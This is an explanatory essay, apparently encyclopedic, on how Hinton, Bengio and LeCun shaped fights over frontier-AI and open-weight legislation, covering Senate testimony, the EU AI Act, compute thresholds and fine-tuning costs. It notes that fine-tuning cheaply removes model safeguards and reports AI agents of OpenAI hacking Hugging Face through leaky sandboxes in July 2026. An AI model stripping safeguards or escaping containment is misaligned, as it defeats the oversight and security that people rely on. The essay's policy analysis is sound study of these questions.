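# Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in the Legislative Fights over Frontier AI and Open-Weight Models

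## The three researchers and what the bills were about

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who helped found deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which underlies today's chatbots, image generators and AI agents. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and newspapers often call them the "godfathers of AI". From 2023, as legislators in the United States and Europe turned to the most capable AI systems, Hinton and Bengio wanted binding safety duties for the companies that build them. LeCun wanted lawmakers to regulate what people do with AI and leave developers free to build models and give them away. Campaigners cited all three in the fights that followed, from California's SB 1047 in 2024 to the federal proposals of December 2026.

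### Three careers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the three the Turing Award for making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). *Neural Net Worth*, a profile in Communications of the ACM from the month of the ceremony, credits Hinton with helping to develop backpropagation, the algorithm that traces a network's errors back through its layers so that training can correct them. It credits LeCun with convolutional networks, which are efficient at recognising images, and Bengio with word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity inside a network. Long before the award, LeCun was a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's laboratory and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs.

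In that 2019 profile, the three also had similar worries, all about what people might do with AI. Hinton mentioned autonomous weapons. LeCun mentioned state surveillance and companies that ignore bias in their algorithms, and Bengio had just helped to issue a declaration on responsible development. Bengio thought human-level AI might take "a very long time", and LeCun said that the best systems had less common sense than a house cat. So the split came after the award. The award is good evidence that all three understand how networks learn, but weaker evidence that they can predict how soon machines will surpass people, and weaker still that they can judge whether a given statute would work.

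Hinton was the first of the three to make a visible sacrifice when he changed his position. Google bought his start-up, DNNresearch, in 2013, according to the Vector Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton*, and he then worked half-time for the company for ten years while keeping his ties to the University of Toronto, where he is now an emeritus professor. He resigned in May 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported. He added that Google had "acted very responsibly", so the resignation does not look like a quarrel with his employer. The reason he gave was that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He still had ties to the industry a year later, when, according to Hogg (2024), he was backing an AI start-up, CuspAI.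 His share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, the subject of the University of Toronto's *In his words*, came on 8 October of that year, nine days after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so the bill's supporters could cite his Turing Award but only later campaigns could cite his Nobel.

Bengio stayed in universities. In 2019 he was a professor in Montréal, scientific director of the research institute Mila and an adviser to Microsoft. In 2023 he decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*. He launched LawZero, a nonprofit, on 3 June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals in it and could serve as a check on AI agents. According to his website, he is now LawZero's co-president and scientific director and chairs the International AI Safety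 Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

LawZero has no product whose sales a safety law would protect, but it has donors. It started with $30 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). The launch statement from LawZero (2025) lists among its backers the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, all prominent funders of work on AI risk. A critic can fairly say that Bengio's laboratory depends on people who already share his fears. But he changed direction two years before LawZero existed, which is evidence against the idea that the money produced those fears. His outlook has also changed since then. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", though he attributed this to his own research.

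LeCun has the most extensive commercial interests of the three. He has been a professor at New York University since 2003 and joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 as founding director of its AI research laboratory, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*. While California debated SB 1047, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its Llama models and opposed the bill. On 19 November 2025 he announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, with Meta as a partner. Meta had by then placed him under Alexandr Wang, the newly recruited head of its "superintelligence" unit, according to Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025).

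The new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), builds "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict the consequences of actions. LeCun is its executive chairman. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia. In August 2026 LeCun also became a partner in a venture fund, 224 Ventures, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*, which mentions his earlier stakes in the AI companies Perplexity and Groq.

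LeCun therefore still had interests at stake after leaving Meta, though different ones. His argument that language models are a poor route to intelligence is also the case for investing in AMI Labs. Still, his views did not change with his employer, which counts against the suspicion that he was repeating Meta's position. He was dismissive of machine intelligence in 2019. In June 2026, half a year after leaving Meta, he gave a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which Vaughan-Nichols (2026) covered in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*. By October he was the only one of the three not deeply worried about AI, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

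In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. LeCun and Bengio accept the same facts about the episode but disagree about its cause. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Bengio's website describes the belief that better sandboxes would solve the problem as "a dangerous myth", and he wants new training methods and stronger oversight. Ordinary security practice and ordinary responsibility for one's own software would solve most of the problem if LeCun is right, but if Bengio is right, a law has to cover how companies train their models.

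### Weights, open release and fine-tuning

A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive.

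Many developers keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send in text and get text back, so the developer can log requests, block some of them, close an account, or repair or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see or block what they do. Full open source also includes the training code, enough information about the training data for others to build a comparable system, and a licence that allows use for any purpose. Many models that their makers call "open source" are only open-weight. The difference matters for research because outsiders can't check what went into a model from its weights alone. It matters much less for the dangers that legislators had in mind, since the weights are enough to run the model and to change it.

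A developer cannot recall an open-weight release. It can delete the file from its own site, but existing copies keep working and the developer has no way to track them. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can find. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023. Within days someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and copies have circulated ever since. This permanence is also a large part of the appeal. A hospital or government that builds on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that a foreign supplier will raise the price, alter the model or cut off access, and a scientist can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

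Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, on a much smaller set of examples, to change what it does. A law firm might use it to teach a model the style of its contracts. Fine-tuning takes little computing power, partly because it doesn't have to adjust every weight. A common method called low-rank adaptation keeps the original table of weights fixed and trains only two thin tables, whose product is added to the original. For a square table of 4,096 rows and columns, that can mean training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

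Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, and someone who holds the weights can train them to stop refusing. This makes it hard for legislators to decide how far the original developer's responsibility should extend. A law could hold the developer responsible for every altered copy, but the developer can't control those copies once it has released the weights. If its responsibility instead ends with the first alteration, anyone can end it by paying for a small fine-tuning run.

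### What a bill has to decide

Legislators can regulate AI models or their uses. Rules on models put duties on the developer before release, such as testing for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. Rules on uses apply to whoever uses the model, such as a bank that scores loan applications or a criminal who writes malware. Supporters of regulating uses argue that one model serves millions of purposes, most of them harmless, that its maker cannot foresee them all, and that much of the harmful conduct is already illegal. Supporters of rules on models reply that regulating uses works only where punishment deters and compensation is possible. A fine will not deter someone planning a mass killing, and compensation cannot undo the deaths. They add that a small agency could supervise frontier developers, because there are far fewer of them than users.

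A bill that regulates models must then specify which ones. Most drafters have reached for a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which the law applies. Engineers estimate that quantity as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six reflects about two operations per weight for each token on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the 10^26 that appears in several American laws and bills. A developer can work this out before training begins, which is the measure's great practical merit. Its weakness is that compute is only a stand-in for danger. As methods improve, developers get the same abilities from less computation, and a fixed line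 lets more and more capable models pass underneath.

Cost is a cruder measure than compute. As chips get cheaper, the same amount of money buys more computation, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger models each year. But it spares small companies and universities, which is why SB 1047 combined cost with compute. A threshold based on capability would come closest to the actual concern, such as whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. But nobody can measure that until the model exists, experts disagree about which tests are good enough, and a developer that wants to avoid being covered by the law has a reason not to test thoroughly.

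The last choice is who pays for harm. Developer liability makes a model's maker legally responsible for harm done with it, including by other people. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care; under strict liability, proof that the product caused the harm is enough. Economists of law often favour placing the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, that is often the developer, who can watch for abuse and stop it. With an open model, the developer's one real chance to prevent harm is when it decides whether to release. Supporters of liability conclude that the law should make developers careful about that decision. Opponents answer that a company that gives a model away earns nothing from each download to offset the risk, so even a small chance of a ruinous judgment could end open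 releases altogether.

### The two coalitions

Hinton and Bengio were the best-known scientists in an alliance of AI safety groups, some labour unions and some employees of the AI laboratories. The unions had their own reasons for joining. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which backed SB 1047, was already fighting studios over digital copies of performers. LeCun's side included Meta, venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, technology trade associations, and many academics and independent developers who work with open models. These academics and developers had little money at stake and considerable credibility, since they could describe losing tools they used every day.

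Each camp accused the other of serving large companies. LeCun's allies spoke of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.02% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million spends 40%. A threshold that exempts small developers weakens this argument, but it does not help a start-up whose product depends on a large open-weight model that its maker no longer dares to release. Supporters of the bills pointed out that big companies were paying lobbyists to defeat them. One way to check the charge of capture is to see whether the largest developers are lobbying for a bill, as they should be if it mainly protects them.

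The coalitions changed from bill to bill because their members wanted different things. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can accept testing rules that an open-weight developer could not meet for copies that others have altered. The same company may oppose a liability clause but accept a duty to publish its safety plan. Unions care more about jobs and performers' rights than about compute thresholds, and investors in start-ups that build on other firms' models do not always want what those firms want.

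## 2023: opposite advice to Washington and Brussels

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring American and European legislators wanted scientists to explain what it meant. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. LeCun declined to sign and said he disagreed with the letter's premise. Hinton didn't sign either, but in May he left Google and began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI.

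On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not. The statement proposed no law, so people who would have disagreed about any particular law could sign it. But it also put Hinton's and Bengio's names beside those of executives whom a law would bind, and within days critics suggested that the companies wanted publicity or favourable rules. In June Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research posed an existential threat, so committees now knew of a famous scientist to invite for either position.

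### Bengio before the Judiciary subcommittee

Bengio testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, said he wanted to use it "to write real laws, enforceable laws", according to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

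Bengio's advice centred on licensing. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he proposed licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which he did not specify. Developers would document their safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards, so that independent auditors could check it. He wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities, and more scrutiny than governments apply to medicines, transport or nuclear power. He also suggested strict rules or bans for highly advanced systems that might develop goals of their own, such as those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system during training. Read broadly, this suggestion would have covered ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tuned by reinforcement learning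 from human ratings.

His proposed licences would also have ended the open release of frontier models. Only licensed people and organisations could have had the code and trained model of a system above "a critical threshold of competency". He saw that this might give a few corporations control of the technology, so he wanted a substantial fraction of licence-holders to be obliged to spread the benefits, through public funding or a public mission.

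He was blunter in person, telling the senators that someone could cheaply retrain a released model as an online troll and that he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal asked for possible fixes, he suggested one was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". Later in the hearing he proposed more narrowly that government define what counts as dangerous, keep the definition up to date, and have developers evaluate new models against it before release. This would allow the release of any model that passed, whereas his first suggestion would stop every large open release. He added that he had supported open source throughout his career and that only a tiny minority of open-source code was dangerous, then quoted Hinton's comparison with nuclear bombs. Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, called the risks of the open models released so far "relatively limited"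 and said he worried about the next two or three years.

Bengio was vague about liability. He listed it among the incentives for developers to take care, and asked in his opening remarks for "liability incentives that bolster safety", but he did not choose between negligence and strict liability. Blumenthal asked whether the witnesses would support a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator, and noted "nodding heads" for the record.

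Bengio also told the subcommittee that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He called this his calculation but did not show it. There were no past cases from which to estimate it, so the figure is mainly evidence of how strongly he felt. He did not think regulation would be enough, because bad actors would ignore it. He wanted governments to fund research on defences in several nonprofit laboratories under international oversight, and to make sure the world spent as much on safety as on making AI more capable.

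### LeCun before the Intelligence Committee

LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee eight weeks later, on 19 September. Its members mostly wanted to talk about national security and China. LeCun appeared as Meta's chief AI scientist, and "we" in his *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) often means the company.

LeCun asked for much less. He wanted democracies to agree on common standards, and regulators to set "appropriate transparency requirements", rules for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and safety measures that were consistent across countries. He cited the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House as a model. Blumenthal had described the first round of those commitments in July as "unspecific and unenforceable". LeCun's statement contains no proposal on licensing or developer liability.

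LeCun argued that open release would make AI safer and spread access to it, but he conceded that not every model "can or should be open sourced". Senator Jon Ossoff said he was unsure what LeCun was proposing and asked whether he wanted a mandate. LeCun answered that government should neither mandate open source nor regulate it "out of existence" (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Open Hearing*, 2024). On liability, he said that people who post AI-written text should be responsible for it. Senator Angus King then asked whether that meant removing Section 230, which shields online platforms from lawsuits over users' posts. LeCun replied that he was not a lawyer and offered to put King in touch with experts.

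The hardest questions were about who should decide whether a model is safe to release. Mark Warner, the committee's chair, said that talk of democratising access reminded him of the early social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later. LeCun said that Meta had vetted the researchers who could download the first LLaMA. Before releasing Llama 2, he said, it had filtered the training data, spent thousands of hours on red-teaming and given the model to friendly hackers. He added that open language models had been available for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". He did not mention that the first LLaMA had leaked within days, which Blumenthal had raised in July. The leak showed that a developer could not control who had the weights even when it tried.

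Another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, agreed with LeCun that openness helps a technology spread, but doubted that it was the best way to reduce harm from powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which outsiders use a model through the company's servers, where the company can enforce rules. When Warner asked whether Congress should simply trust the vendors, LeCun pointed to existing regulation of products such as driver-assistance systems and medical image software. His examples outlined regulation by use, in which the maker of a medical product answers to a regulator but the maker of the underlying model does not. Warner concluded that LeCun would still leave most of the decision to the companies.

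In his testimony, Bengio also spoke for Hinton and LeCun, writing that all three now thought human-level AI plausible within "a few years to a couple of decades". LeCun wrote in his own testimony that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". When he imagined machines reaching that level, he said "a decade or two from now", adding that the number might be wrong. His guess was at the far end of Bengio's range, while Bengio based his case for urgency on the near end.

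### The closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums that autumn to prepare Congress for legislation. Those invited to the first, on 13 September, were mostly company heads, union leaders and campaigners. None of the three laureates was invited, and Mark Zuckerberg represented Meta.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, came closest to the laureates' dispute. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) gives its theme as "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bourgon, who runs a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, told the senators that the old approach to regulation would not work for general AI systems, and argued in writing that people should expect to lose control of them. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor who often sided with LeCun, called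 the fears "vastly overhyped". *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) gives his side. Participants' statements cannot show which arguments persuaded the senators, so the open hearings are much better evidence of how Congress received the laureates' advice.

### The quarrel over capture

On 24 October 2023 Hinton and Bengio published a short paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, with 22 co-authors, including Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman but not LeCun. The authors asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, somewhat less than the equal spending Bengio had wanted in July. They were more definite about liability than he had been, saying that developers of frontier models should be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and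 prevent.

Five days later LeCun wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for regulatory capture, and that Hinton, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark were giving them ammunition for a ban on open research. He argued that Hinton and Bengio's fears, though honest, would leave a small number of companies in control of AI, just as a cynical plan would. He did not accuse the two of wanting to enrich anyone.

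Hinton replied on the same site. He told Ng, who had made a similar accusation, that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. He also suggested another reason for the companies' interest in regulation, which was that meeting an official safety standard would strengthen a firm's position if someone sued it over an accident. Bengio had addressed the danger of concentration in July by proposing licence-holders with public duties. He did not explain who would pay for them to keep up with companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

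LeCun had some evidence for his charge. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Blumenthal's subcommittee in May that Congress should create a licensing agency, and Amodei had asked in July for compulsory tests before release. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed, so the rules they proposed would have burdened them less than they would have burdened Meta. But a company's interest in a rule does not make the rule wrong, and executives still risked little by praising licensing in 2023, since Congress had no bill before it that spelled out what licensing would demand of them. The charge also applied to Meta, LeCun's employer, which had an interest in keeping open release free of conditions.

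Others made the same accusation. The Press Herald reported in November that investors, heads of midsize software companies and open-source advocates saw the big firms' enthusiasm for rules as a way to keep others from following them. President Biden's executive order of 30 October had increased their alarm. Days later, a group of researchers and investors sent Biden a letter about the order's possible effects on open-source AI. The signatories included Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (McNamara 2023, *Open Source AI*).

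The order gave the signatories less to fear than their letter implied. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was above outside estimates for any model then on sale, and the order did not ban publishing weights. It required the Commerce Department to study the subject. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, later requested public comments and listed the falling cost of fine-tuning among the concerns, the point Bengio had raised in July. The signatories still had reason to speak early, because agencies use such studies to decide whether to regulate.

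LeCun's own position is easier to document from Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, where he is the seventeenth signatory listed. It appeared in the week of the executive order and Britain's AI Safety Summit, which Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called "an important moment". Mozilla displays 82 of the 1,821 signatures, and neither Hinton's nor Bengio's is among them, though those of two researchers from Bengio's institute, Mila, are. The signatories admitted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones, and they warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. They also acknowledged having "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". The security expert Bruce Schneier and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, signed both this statement and the extinction statement in May. A person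 could consistently believe that AI might be catastrophic and that openness was part of the defence, although by November the laureates' quarrel had made the two views look opposed.

### The European exemption

In Brussels, the argument was about a nearly finished law, the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use and set strict rules for uses such as hiring or credit scoring, which was close to what LeCun wanted. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

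In November France and Germany, joined by Italy, resisted these duties in the final negotiations, preferring codes of conduct. France had Mistral, a promising developer of open-weight models, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which sold access to closed ones. Ng welcomed the objection, writing in *Keep Open Source Free* (2023) that it had derailed the act "with good reason". He repeated a distinction he shared with LeCun between regulating a technology and regulating its applications.

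Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. The final act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless someone puts them to a high-risk or prohibited use, or to one that requires disclosure, such as a chatbot or a deepfake generator. The exemption for general-purpose models is only partial. Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

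The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so it keeps the exemption. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 and loses it. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it gives the weights away. The act regulates uses of AI and also the models themselves, which LeCun opposed, but it does not require the licence before release that Bengio had wanted.

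Only the outline of LeCun's part in this is known. In September he told the Senate that European start-ups and industry were united against the act because of its details, and that his own knowledge of it was "too superficial" for him to say more. That month the French government appointed him to an advisory committee on AI, along with Arthur Mensch and Cédric O of Mistral. Mensch and O both signed the Mozilla statement, as did Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister. LeCun therefore had access to the people who shaped the French position, but Mistral's commercial interest would explain that position even without his influence. The duties for the largest models resemble what Hinton and Bengio were asking for in October, but Parliament had voted for its version four months earlier, so it is hard to credit their paper with the idea.

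By the end of the year, both sides knew how a Turing laureate could help them. Supporters of binding rules cited Hinton and Bengio to show that the fear of AI was not a sales pitch, and Hinton's resignation was their best evidence. Opponents needed LeCun because a laureate's support, unlike an investor's or chief executive's, let a legislator vote against a safety bill without seeming to reject the science. But LeCun was also identified with his employer, as in the entry "Yann Lecun, Meta" on Mozilla's list.

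## Hinton's comparison of released weights to fissile material

Bengio gave the Senate a list of proposals in 2023, while Hinton argued against open release mostly in lectures and interviews. There he compared publishing the weights of a large model to making nuclear weapons available to anyone. The comparison began as a jibe, but he later made it precise enough to check against evidence.

### From "crazies" to Radio Shack

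In late May 2023, a few weeks after leaving Google, Hinton lectured at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Afterwards he said that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI, according to Tech Monitor. He thought it might work out better if a few big companies, preferably in several countries, developed both AI and ways to control it. Within two months he had made the nuclear comparison, which Bengio quoted to the Senate on 25 July. That autumn Hinton mocked the idea that openness makes AI safer by proposing on X to open-source nuclear weapons too, on the grounds that the good guys would always have bigger ones.

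In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would keep releasing powerful AI openly, which some people welcomed and others found alarming (Princeton Engineering, *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, 2024). Hinton made the best-known version of his comparison on 9 February, when he told a Vector Institute conference in Toronto that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. He added that bad actors could then fine-tune the models "for all sorts of bad things". Balakrishnan and McIntyre reported in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (2024) that he urged regulators to focus on closing off the models' source code. But his point about fine-tuning applies to the weights, since bad actors with only the source code would have nothing to fine-tune. Hinton also told the conference that he had not signed the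 2023 pause letter because he did not think slowing down would solve the problem. He wanted companies to keep the models closed while they went on developing them.

Hinton later made the same argument without the nuclear comparison. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, he called the release of large models "crazy" because cybercriminals could "grab those weights" and fine-tune them (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*). He used the word again on 6 December, when he was in Stockholm to collect his Nobel Prize. He also warned there that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid, so one "crazy person" could cause endless chaos, and that released weights made this much easier (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Nobel organisation).

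The Radio Shack line is weak because a language model is not a finished weapon. Hinton's later version avoids this problem by comparing weights to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. He gives the example of Alabama, which has no atomic bomb because the material is so hard to make. The Manhattan Project's spending supports him on this, since more than four-fifths went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the material and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapon. In Hinton's comparison, training a model corresponds to the work at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and fine-tuning it corresponds to the work at Los Alamos. Publishing the weights lets others fine-tune the model without paying to train it.

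### The premises and the arithmetic

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Training a frontier model costs more than almost any criminal or terrorist group can pay.
2. Anyone who downloads released weights gets the result of that training for nothing.
3. Adapting the model to a harmful purpose is cheap, and people can remove the safeguards on released weights.
4. The developer cannot take the weights back.
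5. Some of the possible harms are so large that nobody can afford to learn about them by trial and error.

Hinton concludes that companies should not release the weights of large models. That conclusion also assumes, though he seldom says so, that keeping the weights secret would keep the models' capabilities away from dangerous people, and that the harm prevented would outweigh the good that open models do.

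The third premise is the easiest to check with numbers. The example is again a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens at six operations per weight per token. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, which are round figures for a common data-centre chip, an hour's rent buys 1.44 × 10^18 operations. The table compares the original training with two fine-tuning runs on the same model. The small run uses 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, about what a firm might use to teach a model its house style. The large run uses 100 times as much text.

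| | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $8.75 million |
| Large fine-tuning run | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 292 | $583 |
| Small fine-tuning run | 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 | 2.9 | $6 |

The number of weights cancels out of the comparison, so the ratio depends only on the amount of text. Training costs 1.5 million times as much as the small run and 15,000 times as much as the large one. The true gap is wider, because $8.75 million covers one successful run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of data. Buntz puts the cost of a large language model at up to $100 million or more. Fine-tuning also takes work beyond the run itself, since somebody has to collect suitable examples and know whether the result works. The largest models are hard to run, too. A model with a trillion weights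 takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight and needs a cluster of expensive chips, although people can rent those by the hour. These difficulties don't close a gap of several orders of magnitude, so Hinton is right that released weights remove the main financial barrier to having a capable model, though having one is still some way from having a weapon.

### Where weights and uranium differ

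Fissile material is heavy, radioactive and countable, and a bomb uses it up. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors check that such amounts have not gone missing. Weights are a file that a million people can hold at once. This difference makes a release more dangerous than the comparison suggests, and also harder to control. A government that stops its own companies from releasing weights gains little if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model, and China "has embraced open-weight models", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The American attempt to restrict such models in 2026 therefore had to deal with foreign releases as well as domestic ones.

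Hinton himself named another difference in February 2025, when he said on Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025) that atomic bombs "aren't good for anything good", while most uses of AI are very good. In July he told One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025) that this was why he did not expect a treaty like those on nuclear arms. He said countries would not give up a technology that improves healthcare and education, or open all their servers to inspectors. These benefits weaken the Radio Shack version of the comparison more than the fissile-material version, since uranium also fuels power stations and governments still do not let shops sell it in enriched form. Hinton's allies can add that patients and pupils could get most of the benefit from models on a developer's servers. But they would lose the advantages of openness that LeCun bases his case on, such as independence from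 the supplier.

Hinton's answer to that loss has become harder to defend. In 2023 he was willing to leave the technology to a few big companies. Two years later, when a One Decision host suggested that AI might favour autocratic government, he called Elon Musk and Zuckerberg oligarchs and made clear that he did not trust them to control it. These views are compatible only if he relies on governments to supervise the companies closely. Without that supervision, keeping weights closed would strengthen people he distrusts.

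The objection about materials and skill is stronger because it reverses the comparison. For the atomic bomb, the fissile material was harder to obtain than the design. A language model supplies information, so it is more like the design. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon must still obtain materials, handle them safely and master laboratory techniques that people mostly learn by practice. If those are the main obstacles, releasing weights does not provide what is hardest to obtain.

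Hinton in effect replies by pointing to cybercrime, where the weapon is software and the attacker needs no laboratory. The comparison fits better there, but the harm is usually smaller than the word "nuclear" suggests, and his evidence was thin. In the Nobel interview he said that phishing attacks had risen 1,200% in a year, "probably largely" because of language models. That figure does not separate AI from other causes or open models from closed ones. For biology, his side relies on a forecast that models will get better at guiding a beginner through practical work. In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a timeframe for this. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he thought open-weight models could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people.

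Defenders can use released weights too. A hospital can use an open model to look for holes in its own software without sending the code to another company, and researchers can study how a model fails. Openness works better for ordinary software than for weights, because maintainers can fix a flaw in software and send out the repair, but nobody can repair the copies of a model that other people hold. The same model could also help defenders in one field and attackers in another, since a software company can sometimes patch a hole within days, while health services need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

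Hinton's hopes for defence are closer to his opponents' than his joke on X suggested. In the One Decision interview, he said the only hope was for those with the most resources to build powerful, benevolent AIs that would keep the malicious ones under control. Like his opponents' plan, this relies on the good guys having more powerful AI. But his version requires them to stay ahead, and each open release narrows their lead.

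Finally, the barrier to building a capable model is falling anyway. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell to a third each year, a $100 million model would cost about $137,000 to match after six years, and a criminal group could train its own. In the same interview, Hinton described a quicker route called distillation, in which a developer trains a small network to copy a large one's predictions. He thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably done this. A company that sells access to a closed model is selling those predictions, so keeping the weights secret only partly protects the model's abilities. His allies can answer that a delay of even two or three years gives defenders time to prepare. That is a good argument for holding back the newest models for a while, but not for keeping any model closed permanently.

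### The marginal-risk test

Most of these objections concern something the nuclear comparison leaves out, which is how much a dangerous person could already do without the weights. Researchers call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it does not.

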